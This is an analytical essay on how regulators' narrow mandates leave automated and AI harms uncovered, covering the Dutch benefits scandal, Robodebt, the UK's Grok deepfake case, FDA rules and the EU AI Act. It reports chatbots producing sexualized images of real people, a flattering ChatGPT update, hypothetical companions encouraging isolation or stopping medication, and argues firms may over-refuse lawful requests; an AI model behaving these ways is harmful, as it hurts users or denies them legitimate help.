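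The authority published its findings in July 2020. The tax office had recorded whether Dutch applicants held a second nationality, which it did not need to know to decide who qualified. It should have deleted those records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax office had used nationality data to combat organized fraud and in an automated system that sorted applications by risk.

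The authority called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". "Improper" has a legal meaning here, because the GDPR requires organizations to process data fairly, and the Dutch version expresses "fairly" with a word close to "properly". By treating discrimination as a form of improper processing, the privacy regulator could condemn it without using the powers of an equality body.

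In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, "decision imposing a fine", 2021), or about €2 for each person whose second nationality was still on file in 2018. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the fine could not undo what had happened to the families but was an important step in a wider recovery, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

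The finding did not cover the size of the debts. Under the tax office's all-or-nothing approach, a parent who made a small mistake in the paperwork, or could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, might have to return the whole year's allowance. For example, if a mother received €12,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution, the tax office could demand all €12,000. Every fact in her file might be correct, and a parent with only a Dutch passport would owe the same amount. If the tax office had deleted every record of a second nationality in 2014, it might have selected different parents for checks, but each parent it caught in a small mistake would still have faced a demand for the whole allowance.

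Other institutions had to deal with that. The National Ombudsman criticized the harsh treatment of parents at one childminding agency in 2017. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary committee then examined the whole affair and reported in December 2020. It found institutional bias and officials who had hidden information or misled parliament, according to an article included in testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month.

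The Dutch case is therefore only partial evidence that narrow mandates cause harm. The data protection authority could not have canceled a disproportionate debt, but a court with full power over those debts had examined and upheld them. The narrow mandate also affected how people remember the scandal. The authority's findings were specific and easy to cite, and they described a biased system, so the scandal became known abroad mainly as one about bias. A government that learned only about the bias could remove nationality from its software and keep the all-or-nothing rule.

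### Robodebt: enough power and no result

Australia's Robodebt scheme also produced false debts on a large scale, but it did not sort people by nationality. It began in 2015 as an automated way to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded money back from anyone who could not.

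The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income is $26,000, so the program assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight. She then appears to have concealed $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and may have to find old payslips to disprove $13,000 of income she didn't have in that time. The calculation was also unlawful, because social security law required the department to work out what people had actually earned in the relevant period.

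An office restricted to privacy or discrimination could have struggled to investigate Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had no such restriction. The Ombudsman Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) defines the mandate mainly by who took the action. The Ombudsman may investigate any action by a department that "relates to a matter of administration", with or without a complaint. The exclusions include the actions of ministers, judges and intelligence agencies. The Ombudsman could therefore investigate the department's daily use of Robodebt, though a cabinet decision to approve it might have been excluded.

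The Ombudsman may report that an action appears to have been contrary to law, that it rested on a mistake of law or fact, or that it was "otherwise, in all the circumstances, wrong". The nurse's misread permit would fit at least two of those descriptions. The Act also lets the Ombudsman compel people to produce documents, including legal advice given to a department. The Ombudsman can refer a question about the use of a power to a tribunal for an advisory opinion. If a department ignores a report, the Ombudsman can take it to the Prime Minister and then to Parliament. The Ombudsman cannot cancel a debt or order a department to stop.

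That text dates from 2025, eight years after the main investigation, but other sources confirm that the important powers existed at the time. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) cites the Ombudsman's explicit power to start an investigation without a complaint, and blames the office's passive approach for leaving victims dependent on the courts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the Ombudsman's power to consult a tribunal carry over to a new tribunal, which makes sense only if the Ombudsman already had that power. So the Ombudsman had the power to question whether Robodebt was lawful.

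The office did investigate. Complaints arrived in large numbers in 2016 and 2017, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix some of its problems. The Ombudsman published its report that April. The scheme resumed and ran until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging did not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the April report as having found the scheme consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission thought the report gave that impression by avoiding the question of whether the scheme was lawful. It found that the report's silence and lack of clarity gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

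Part of the explanation is that the Ombudsman was deceived. One of the two departments involved had obtained legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman's staff eventually saw the advice, it came with a false explanation that officials had since changed the proposal, and without the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown this was untrue. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and called this serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her to prosecutors because some of the key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

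The Ombudsman's office could have protected itself better by issuing formal notices requiring the departments to produce documents. It never did so, and its requests received incomplete answers, according to *Chapter 1* of the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's report on a later reform bill. Refusing to comply with a notice without a reasonable excuse was an offense, while refusing a request carried no penalty. The Royal Commission suggested that the office had assumed public servants would cooperate in good faith.

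The acting Ombudsman also took none of the available steps to have the legal question settled. His staff had drafted a passage on legality, and the Royal Commission said he could have published it even with the question still open. In its view, the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" because supporters of the scheme could use the report against critics. Matthew Groves, a law professor who studied the office's two Robodebt inquiries, notes that the Royal Commission judged the office to have essentially failed its mission (Groves, 2025).

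A lack of public records contributed here too, although nobody had screened the cases out. People who challenged their debts often won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but its first-level social security rulings were not public, so each claimant could win and still believe the case was a one-off. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, this also spared the social services department the bad publicity it would have faced if people had known how many rulings there were. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government, who had every reason to stress the point, said that officials had neither appealed nor acted on 424 such rulings.

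The Royal Commission recommended publishing rulings that involve significant questions of law. It also proposed a body to audit automated government decisions for their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. Such an auditor could have asked, before any complaint arrived, how often averaging was wrong. It would have added expertise and regular checks to a system that already had the legal power to examine the program.

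Parliament's changes to the Ombudsman Act focused on helping the Ombudsman get evidence. Public servants must now use their best endeavors to assist the Ombudsman and may face disciplinary action if they do not, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The Ombudsman's staff can also search departments' electronic records remotely. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, told the Senate committee that these changes were piecemeal and would not resolve anyone's complaint, since the Ombudsman still could not impose a decision. Groves answered that the changes were a small and sensible part of a wider set of reforms. Departments can still reject the Ombudsman's conclusions, but they will find it harder to hide the advice on which those conclusions depend.

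## Regulators defined by a kind of service or product

The Australian Ombudsman could investigate Robodebt because the office's mandate covered almost anything a government department did, automated or not. Regulators of private companies often oversee a particular kind of service or product instead. When a new technology causes harm, they first have to establish that it is something they regulate.

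Ofcom met this problem with xAI's chatbot Grok, which people could use through its account on the social network X or through a standalone service. In early January 2026, reports described people using the account on X to make and share sexualized images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It had no power to investigate the standalone service for creating such images.

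### Three kinds of service

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its categories of service suit an earlier internet. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes three of them. A user-to-user service lets people share material with other users, as a social network does. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts only with the person using it, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

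A service's category also determines its duties. User-to-user and search services must assess the risk that people will come across illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. A pornography service that is neither has essentially one duty, to keep children out with effective age checks.

The Online Safety Act can cover a company without covering much of what its chatbot produces. A social network's illegal-content duties apply to "user-generated content", which the Act limits to material that another user may encounter through the service. A search service's duties apply to what people may encounter in search results. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the law lecturer Rei-Anderson (2026) concludes that neither set of duties covers what a language model generates for one person in a private chat.

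Ofcom had earlier taken a broader view. In an open letter in November 2024, after reports of suicides related to chatbots, it wrote that if users built a chatbot and made it available to others on a site, anything the chatbot produced was user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because other users are unlikely to encounter a private conversation between one person and a bot.

### One image by three routes

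Suppose a man wants to turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude picture of her. He could get an identical picture in several ways, and the Act treats those ways differently.

If he asks the Grok account on X and the picture appears in a public reply, other users may see it. X must therefore assess the risk of such images, take appropriate steps to stop people in the UK from seeing them, and remove them quickly once it knows about them. Ofcom judges whether the company's precautions were good enough, but does not order it to delete particular posts. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom (2026).

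If he makes the picture in the standalone service and keeps it on his phone, the illegal-content duties do not apply, because no other user encounters it and no search produced it. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must check that he is an adult. He is 34, so he passes, and xAI has met its duty. The age check protects children from seeing pornography but does not protect the woman in the picture. By January 2026 Ofcom had fined an AI "nudification" site, a service for making fake nudes of people, but for lacking robust age checks.

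If he later uploads the file to X, the picture becomes user-generated content and X's duties apply to it.

The third route is search, as when another man types the woman's name into a chatbot that searches the web and finds the picture on someone's website. The picture is now search content, so the chatbot's owner should have taken steps to reduce the risk of showing it. Rei-Anderson sees some doubt even here, because the Act defines search results as material presented in response to a search request "made by the user", and the chatbot may have produced the search request itself. If the chatbot searched the web and then generated a new picture of her, the search duties would probably cover only the material it had found.

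### Who could examine the standalone service

In a statement on February 3, Ofcom (2026) said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok, and that only the government and Parliament could change its powers. It was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks and considering an investigation into the company's age checks. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, therefore overstates the decision by recording it as placing xAI outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

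The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day. Its powers come from data protection law, which applies whenever a company handles information about an identifiable person. A photograph of the colleague is her personal data, whether the fake made from it is public or stays on one man's phone. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* contrasts this with Ofcom's powers, which depend on whether people share the image. The ICO could ask whether xAI had a lawful basis for using people's pictures to develop Grok, and whether it built in safeguards against harmful fakes.

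The police had some powers as well. Possessing a sexual image of a child was already a crime, even if a computer had generated it, and so was sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent. Creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to create it, became an offense on February 6, three days after Ofcom's statement. For a fake nude of an adult, the powers looked like this:

| What happens to the image | Ofcom | ICO | Police |
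|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts it on X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone makes it in the standalone service and keeps it | Age checks only | Yes | From February 6, 2026 |
| A chatbot finds it on a website | Probably | Probably | Yes, against whoever posted it |

Every row contains a "yes", so the harm in the Grok scandal was not uncovered in the strict sense. But a second regulator, the ICO, could act only because the fake could be treated as a misuse of personal data. That approach works well for a picture of a real woman, but much less well if the chatbot draws a child who does not exist or encourages a lonely user to kill himself, because the main harm in those cases has little to do with how a company handles anyone's data.

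### The investigation Ofcom could open

Ofcom had full powers over X but had not reached a decision by its update of October 14, 2026, nine months into the case. It had sent X legally binding demands for information, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that this work uncovered a fault in X's age gate that, in some circumstances, let accounts open pornography without proof of their owner's age. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

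Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. It stopped assessing whether X had met its duties to protect children from legal but harmful material and made no findings on those duties, though it may return to them. It was still gathering evidence on illegal content and aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision.

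The investigation may still have had some effect. Three days after it opened, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. But Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

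A victim whose picture appeared on X had a regulator with the right mandate, but nine months later that regulator had not ruled. Closing the gap for standalone chatbots would give other victims the same protection and also subject them to the same delays.

### How the UK is closing the gap

The government had heard about possible gaps in the law on chatbots before the Grok scandal. In the House of Commons on November 12, 2025, a minister promised to look at any such gaps. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee replied that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Online Safety Act covered generative AI at all, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, appeared before the same committee on December 3, and Ofcom cites that hearing as the source of the government's commitment to look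 at how chatbots should be regulated. A week later, the junior minister for AI asked lawmakers to point out any gaps, according to Hersey's *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (2025). Ofcom published its list of what fell outside the Act on December 18, less than three weeks before it contacted X about Grok.

In February 2026 the UK government promised to "move fast" to close what it called a legal loophole. On March 2 it announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. Explaining the change in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services". The bill became law on April 29.

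The amendment added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets a minister extend the Act to more AI services by regulation, but it did not itself bring any chatbot under Ofcom. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), this power lets ministers act once they have consulted and gathered evidence, without "waiting for another suitable bill".

A minister may use the power only to reduce the risk to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious crimes that the Act calls priority offenses. The new duties must correspond to or resemble duties already in the Act. The regulations may exempt some kinds of service or apply only to companies that meet a set threshold. They can cover a foreign company if people in the UK can use its service and the service poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

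Parliament must also approve the regulations in draft. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reports critics' fears that the government's proposals would weaken democratic scrutiny. The fears are reasonable, because lawmakers can normally only accept or reject such a draft. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* notes that the amendment would let ministers change any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. During the Lords debate on March 18, a speaker asked for an assurance that ministers would not use the power to change the rules for services unrelated to AI.

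On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government will put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). It covers chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the consultation proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom and asks how to close the gap rather than whether to.

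By the time the consultation closes, almost a year will have passed since Ofcom said it could not act, even though the government wanted the change, had a bill at hand and chose the quicker method. Most of that year passed after Parliament had granted the power, because the government took more than seven months to begin consulting on how to use it. A power to amend the law means ministers don't have to wait for a new bill, but someone still has to work out what a chatbot company should do.

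Deciding what the Act should require of chatbot companies is harder than deciding which companies to include. A social network can find an illegal post and delete it. But when a chatbot generates an illegal picture in a private chat, deleting it afterward achieves little because the user already has it. The company has to prevent the picture by changing the model, blocking some requests or checking the output before the user sees it. The Act directs social networks to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which helps little with a picture that only one person ever sees. Rei-Anderson argues that the Act was built to limit the spread of harmful material, so adding chatbots to its list might not accomplish much without a deeper rethink. The government seems to accept part of this argument, since its memorandum says that chatbots will need more tailored duties.

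The Crime and Policing Act also makes it a crime to make or supply nudification tools. According to Computing, the ban covers tools specifically designed or adapted for that purpose, so a general chatbot that can also undress people in photographs may fall outside it.

### What the proposal leaves out

The amendment power covers only illegal content and crime, so a standalone chatbot could still do a great deal of harm lawfully. It might tell a woman with an eating disorder how to hide her weight loss from her family, agree with a man's delusion that his neighbors are spying on him, or persuade a widower to stop seeing his friends. In each case, the company probably would not have breached any duty under the proposed rules.

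Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) makes the same criticism but uses a doubtful example. The law firm says that material encouraging suicide or self-harm is dangerous but legal, whereas the government lists it among the illegal content its proposal would cover.

Material like the firm's example may be hard to classify when a machine produces it. Under the Online Safety Act, a company must infer whether all the elements of an offense are present, including any intent, which for a bot's content means the intent of whoever controls the bot. Suppose a chatbot tells a despairing man that his family would be better off without him. A person who sent him that message to encourage his suicide would be committing a crime. The chatbot has no criminal intent, and its maker almost certainly did not want it to give that reply. The speaker in the Lords debate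 therefore asked the government to remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). If the regulations keep the present test, Ofcom could gain power over the chatbot while its most dangerous replies still do not count as illegal content. Fake nudes are easier to deal with because the user who asks for one supplies the intent.

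Other rules should give children some protection against lawful harm. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers require online services to restrict children's access or limit their time. The government also plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and require breaks for users under 18, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). Adults would have no equivalent protection. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both adults and children turn to them for companionship.

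### The American definition of a medical device

In the United States, a chatbot that people use for emotional support might come under the FDA, which regulates medical devices. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. This definition depends on the product's intended purpose, whereas the British categories depend mostly on what a service can do. The FDA judges the maker's intention from evidence such as its advertising, the product's design and how the company sells it.

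In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also leaves low-risk products alone under its "general wellness" policy if they claim only to help with things like relaxation, stress or sleep. A product that claims to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside that policy.

A company could sell one language model under three names, advertising the first as a treatment for depression, the second as a friend who helps you unwind, and the third as an assistant for any task. A suicidal user could send all three the same message and get the same terrible reply. The first is a medical device, and the company should have shown the FDA evidence about its safety before selling it. The second will probably pass as a wellness product, unless the FDA decides it is too risky for the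 agency's wellness policy or that its design shows a medical purpose. The third is unlikely to count as a device at all, even if far more people confide in it than in the other two.

The law therefore puts the heaviest burden on companies that openly say they are treating people. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that relied on scripted replies, closed its app in 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The FDA had not authorized any mental-health devices that use generative AI when it asked its outside advisers in November 2025 how to regulate them. People who wanted to discuss their feelings with a modern chatbot were using general assistants and companion apps, which mostly avoided medical claims.

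A company can also change a general assistant overnight without involving the FDA. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The Federal Trade Commission has a general power over unfair business practices, so it can act against companies whose products are not medical devices.

Both countries' definitions let companies influence whether a regulator covers them without making their chatbots' replies any safer. An American company can remove the word "therapy" from its website, and a British one can remove web search and the button for sharing conversations.

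### The case for narrow definitions

A medical regulator has good reason not to oversee most products that make people feel better. Self-help books, recordings of ocean sounds and diary apps can all affect someone's mood. If each needed evidence from a clinical trial, few would reach the public, and the FDA would have less time to review devices such as pacemakers.

The stronger objection to broad definitions is that they could restrict free expression. A company that faces a fine of 10% of its revenue for illegal content, but no penalty for refusing lawful requests, will probably refuse too many of them. It may refuse to help a nurse who asks which overdoses are fatal, a novelist writing about a terrorist, or a woman who wants help describing her rape to the police. These refusals are also harder for other people to notice than a social network's deletion of lawful posts, because only the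 person who asked the chatbot will know about them.

Privacy is another concern. Rei-Anderson warns that regulators might read the illegal-content duties as requiring companies to monitor individual conversations. Some companies already do. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a Canadian user's account for violent activities, and the company suspended it but did not tell the police. The user later carried out a school shooting, and Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI to explain. Such a case may well lead a government to want companies to monitor users more closely and report more of them, even though most of those reported would never have hurt anyone.

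Broad rules could also damage open-source AI. Rei-Anderson questions whether a site like Hugging Face could assess every model it hosts for the risk of illegal output. If it could not, it might have to remove models that researchers and small companies use for ordinary work. Rei-Anderson would rather rely on existing routes such as privacy law to deal with the Grok images than have the government extend the Act hastily.

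These are good reasons to limit what a regulator may require, but they do not justify the boundary the UK had in 2026. A conversation with a chatbot is no less private when the chatbot can search the web, yet web search is one of the features that bring a chatbot under the Act. Fake nudes of real people and sexual images of children also have a very weak claim to protection as free expression, and Parliament has made it a crime to create either.

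A regulator can sometimes find out whether a chatbot is dangerous without reading private conversations. Ofcom used its own accounts to test Grok on X. It could test a standalone chatbot the same way, by asking it to undress a consenting adult in a photograph and recording whether it refused. The danger to open-source projects is more serious. Ministers could reduce it through the exemptions and thresholds that section 216A allows, if they accept that some harmful models will then fall outside the rules.

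The defense is much stronger for lawful conversations. Nobody has a reliable test for when a chatbot's companionship becomes harmful, and an adult who talks to one for three hours every night may be getting worse or may just be coping with a divorce. If Ofcom could fine companies for harmful but lawful conversations with adults, it would have to decide which lawful conversations adults should not have. The case for leaving that power out of the regulations is therefore reasonable, although the widower who stops seeing his friends will still have no regulator to complain to.

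## Lists of high-risk uses in the EU AI Act

Britain and the United States had to fit chatbots into laws written for other products. The European Union wrote a law about AI, so its drafters could have put strict duties on every AI system, but they reserved most of those duties for a list of uses.

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as "product safety legislation at heart". It treats AI systems as products that must meet safety requirements, which are stricter for riskier systems. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer, an organization that uses the system in its work, has fewer.

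### How the Act sorts a system

The 2024 text of the Act, reproduced on agora.eto.tech, excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to each member country. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the same face-recognition program could be subject to the Act when police use it and exempt when an intelligence agency does.

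The Act also excludes systems built solely for scientific research and tests a company runs before it markets a system, unless those tests take place in real-world conditions. The rules on uses therefore do not apply to a lab experiment on an unreleased chatbot. Companies that market general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate duties and a Code of Practice to help them comply.

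If the Act applies, the next step is to check the bans in Article 5. For example, a provider may not market a system that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits someone's age, disability or poverty, in a way that causes significant harm.

Article 6 defines high-risk systems in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas counts under Annex III only if its specific use is listed. The essential services area, for instance, lists pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

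Article 6(3) exempts some systems that match a listed use but pose no significant risk, such as a program that only converts job applications into a common format. Systems that profile people never qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened that registration. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons, so a journalist can see that a company claims the exemption but not why. National authorities can still request the full assessment. Under Article 80, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, they can also reclassify a system and order the provider to comply.

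The Act imposes few duties for systems outside these categories. Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and has separate rules for deepfakes.

### A CV sorter and a companion chatbot

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the program is high-risk. It also profiles applicants, so the provider cannot use the exemption.

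The program's provider will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It may assess its own compliance before selling the program. It must then monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents. Employers must assign a competent person to oversee the program and must tell applicants they are using it.

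The accuracy requirement covers some of the harm that equality bodies cannot address, because a provider can breach it even if the program makes errors at the same rate for every group.

Suppose another company sells a chatbot as a friend for lonely people. None of the eight areas concerns friendship or emotional support. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that most self-help chatbots that are not medical devices would not fit any listed use. It treats AI companions in much the same way.

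There are exceptions. A chatbot sold to treat depression is probably a medical device. One that recognizes emotions can be high-risk, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A chatbot that infers a widower's sadness from the sound of his voice is therefore high-risk, while one that reads a typed message saying he has not left the house in a week is unlisted, even if both give him the same advice.

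The ban on manipulation might apply if the chatbot used guilt to stop him logging off and he came to significant harm. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that was simply pleasant to talk to, even if he gradually stopped seeing his friends.

The responsible authority depends partly on who built the underlying model. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, supervise most other systems. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts.

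| | CV sorter | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Category | High-risk | Usually unlisted |
| Main duties | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy | Tell users it is a machine; avoid the banned practices |
| Authority over the provider, if it built its own general-purpose model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Authority over the provider, if it uses another company's model | National authority | National authority, unless the chatbot is part of a very large platform |

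An employer that buys the CV sorter remains under national supervision in either case. If a national authority suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the Act, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office can refuse, but it must reply within four months, either saying that it will act or explaining why it won't.

### Power to examine without power to order

Article 79, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for orders only against systems that do not comply with the Act, though it appears to cover unlisted systems. A market surveillance authority must evaluate any AI system for compliance if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

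Suppose 40 families report that a companion app encouraged their relatives to stop taking psychiatric medication. The authority opens an evaluation and finds that the app tells users it is a machine, does not manipulate them in a way the Act bans, and is not used for any of the listed high-risk purposes. The app therefore complies with the Act, mainly because the Act imposes few requirements on it.

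Article 82 deals with systems that are dangerous despite complying with the Act, but it covers only a "high-risk AI system" (RGPD, *Article 82*). An authority could use it against a CV sorter that passed every check and still harmed applicants, but not against the companion app, which is unlisted. The Act therefore gives authorities a broad power to examine unlisted systems but a much narrower power to order changes to them.

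Authorities may be able to act under other EU law. The AI Act incorporates a general regulation on market surveillance, which allows measures against products liable to compromise users' health or safety. An authority could argue that this regulation applies to the companion app, but the company would reply that Article 82 deals specifically with compliant AI and leaves out unlisted systems, and a court might have to decide. The General Product Safety Regulation may also allow action against consumer products.

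The Act can also make it harder for member countries to close this gap with their own laws on companion apps. Smuha points out that the Act prevents countries from imposing national restrictions on AI unless it explicitly authorizes them. Countries can still apply general laws on crime, consumer protection or privacy, but one that wrote special safety rules for companion apps could face a claim that EU law had already settled the matter.

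### What rights authorities gain

Article 77 lets equality bodies, privacy regulators and similar authorities see information that companies and regulators create or keep under the Act. Before 2026, it covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the authorities could request documents directly. The European Union's Omnibus removed the reference to Annex III and routed requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the company if necessary. The authorities can still approach companies themselves where other laws give them that power.

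This could help an equality body investigate the CV sorter by letting it see the provider's test results, which a rejected applicant would have almost no chance of obtaining. The wider wording will probably matter less for the companion app, since its provider does not have to produce the same technical records.

Article 77 gives an authority access to documents only where it needs the information for its existing work, "within the limits of their jurisdiction", so this access does not enlarge its mandate. But an equality body that found that the CV sorter's errors were spread evenly across groups could pass its findings to the market surveillance authority, because the two must now assist each other and exchange information where necessary. In that respect the Act is better than the American system that would have closed the nurse's file over her misread permit.

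### Who can add to the list

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the systems are intended for one of the existing areas and pose at least as much risk as those already on the list. When it compares the risks, the Commission must consider 11 criteria, including how vulnerable the affected people are and how easily the harm could be reversed.

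Adding a new area therefore requires legislation. The Commission could probably add tenant-screening programs to the list if it accepted that renting a home counts as using an essential private service. That would help the 300 people turned away by the hypothetical landlord's program. The Commission could not add companion chatbots as a class, however dangerous they proved, unless it could plausibly place them in one of the eight existing areas.

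Even an addition within an existing area takes effect only if neither of the EU's two legislative bodies objects. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

It is also unclear when the Commission can start using this power. The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, and artificialintelligenceact.eu says the article applies from December 2, 2027. But another article grants the power from August 2024, so the Commission might argue that it could act sooner.

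Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the areas of high-risk use or add new ones, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. Neither review obliges the Commission to change anything.

If the Commission waited until August 2028 to propose a new area, the change would be adopted in spring 2029 if it moved as fast as the Omnibus, which took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. If it took about three years, as the original Act did, it would be adopted in 2031. The Commission could make a proposal earlier, and companies might then get some time to prepare.

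### The first review

The Commission published its first yearly review in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It proposed no additions to Annex III. Most national authorities thought it too early for changes, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

Around a fifth of the 547 responses to a public consultation suggested additions to the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission reported that a substantial number of respondents considered the list adequate, but that number included people who had left the question blank.

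Several of the suggestions pointed out gaps one would expect in a list. Respondents said it was unclear whether Annex III covered tenant screening, and that it omitted car and home insurance. One member country proposed adding systems that help decide who gets a driver's license or a gun permit. The Commission replied that there was "scant evidence" for treating these as high-risk, and promised to monitor them.

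The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025, taken from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission selected about 30% for closer study. A third of those, or roughly 380, probably belonged to the areas in Annex III. Many matched a listed use, but "a considerable number" belonged to an area without clearly matching any use listed under it. Political disinformation was the main example.

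These figures are more useful for finding missing uses than missing areas, because none of the Commission's six incident categories was for harm in an area that Annex III leaves out. The data also came mostly from press reports, and the Commission warned that the records were incomplete and often too brief to classify. The figures show that the listed uses are too narrow in places, but not how much harm goes uncovered.

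The Commission's plan to gather evidence on companion chatbots over the coming years, especially once the high-risk rules apply, has a similar weakness. Those rules will require monitoring and incident reports from providers of listed systems, so they will produce little information about most companion chatbots. Authorities would have to look for that information themselves, through complaints, research or evaluations under Article 79.

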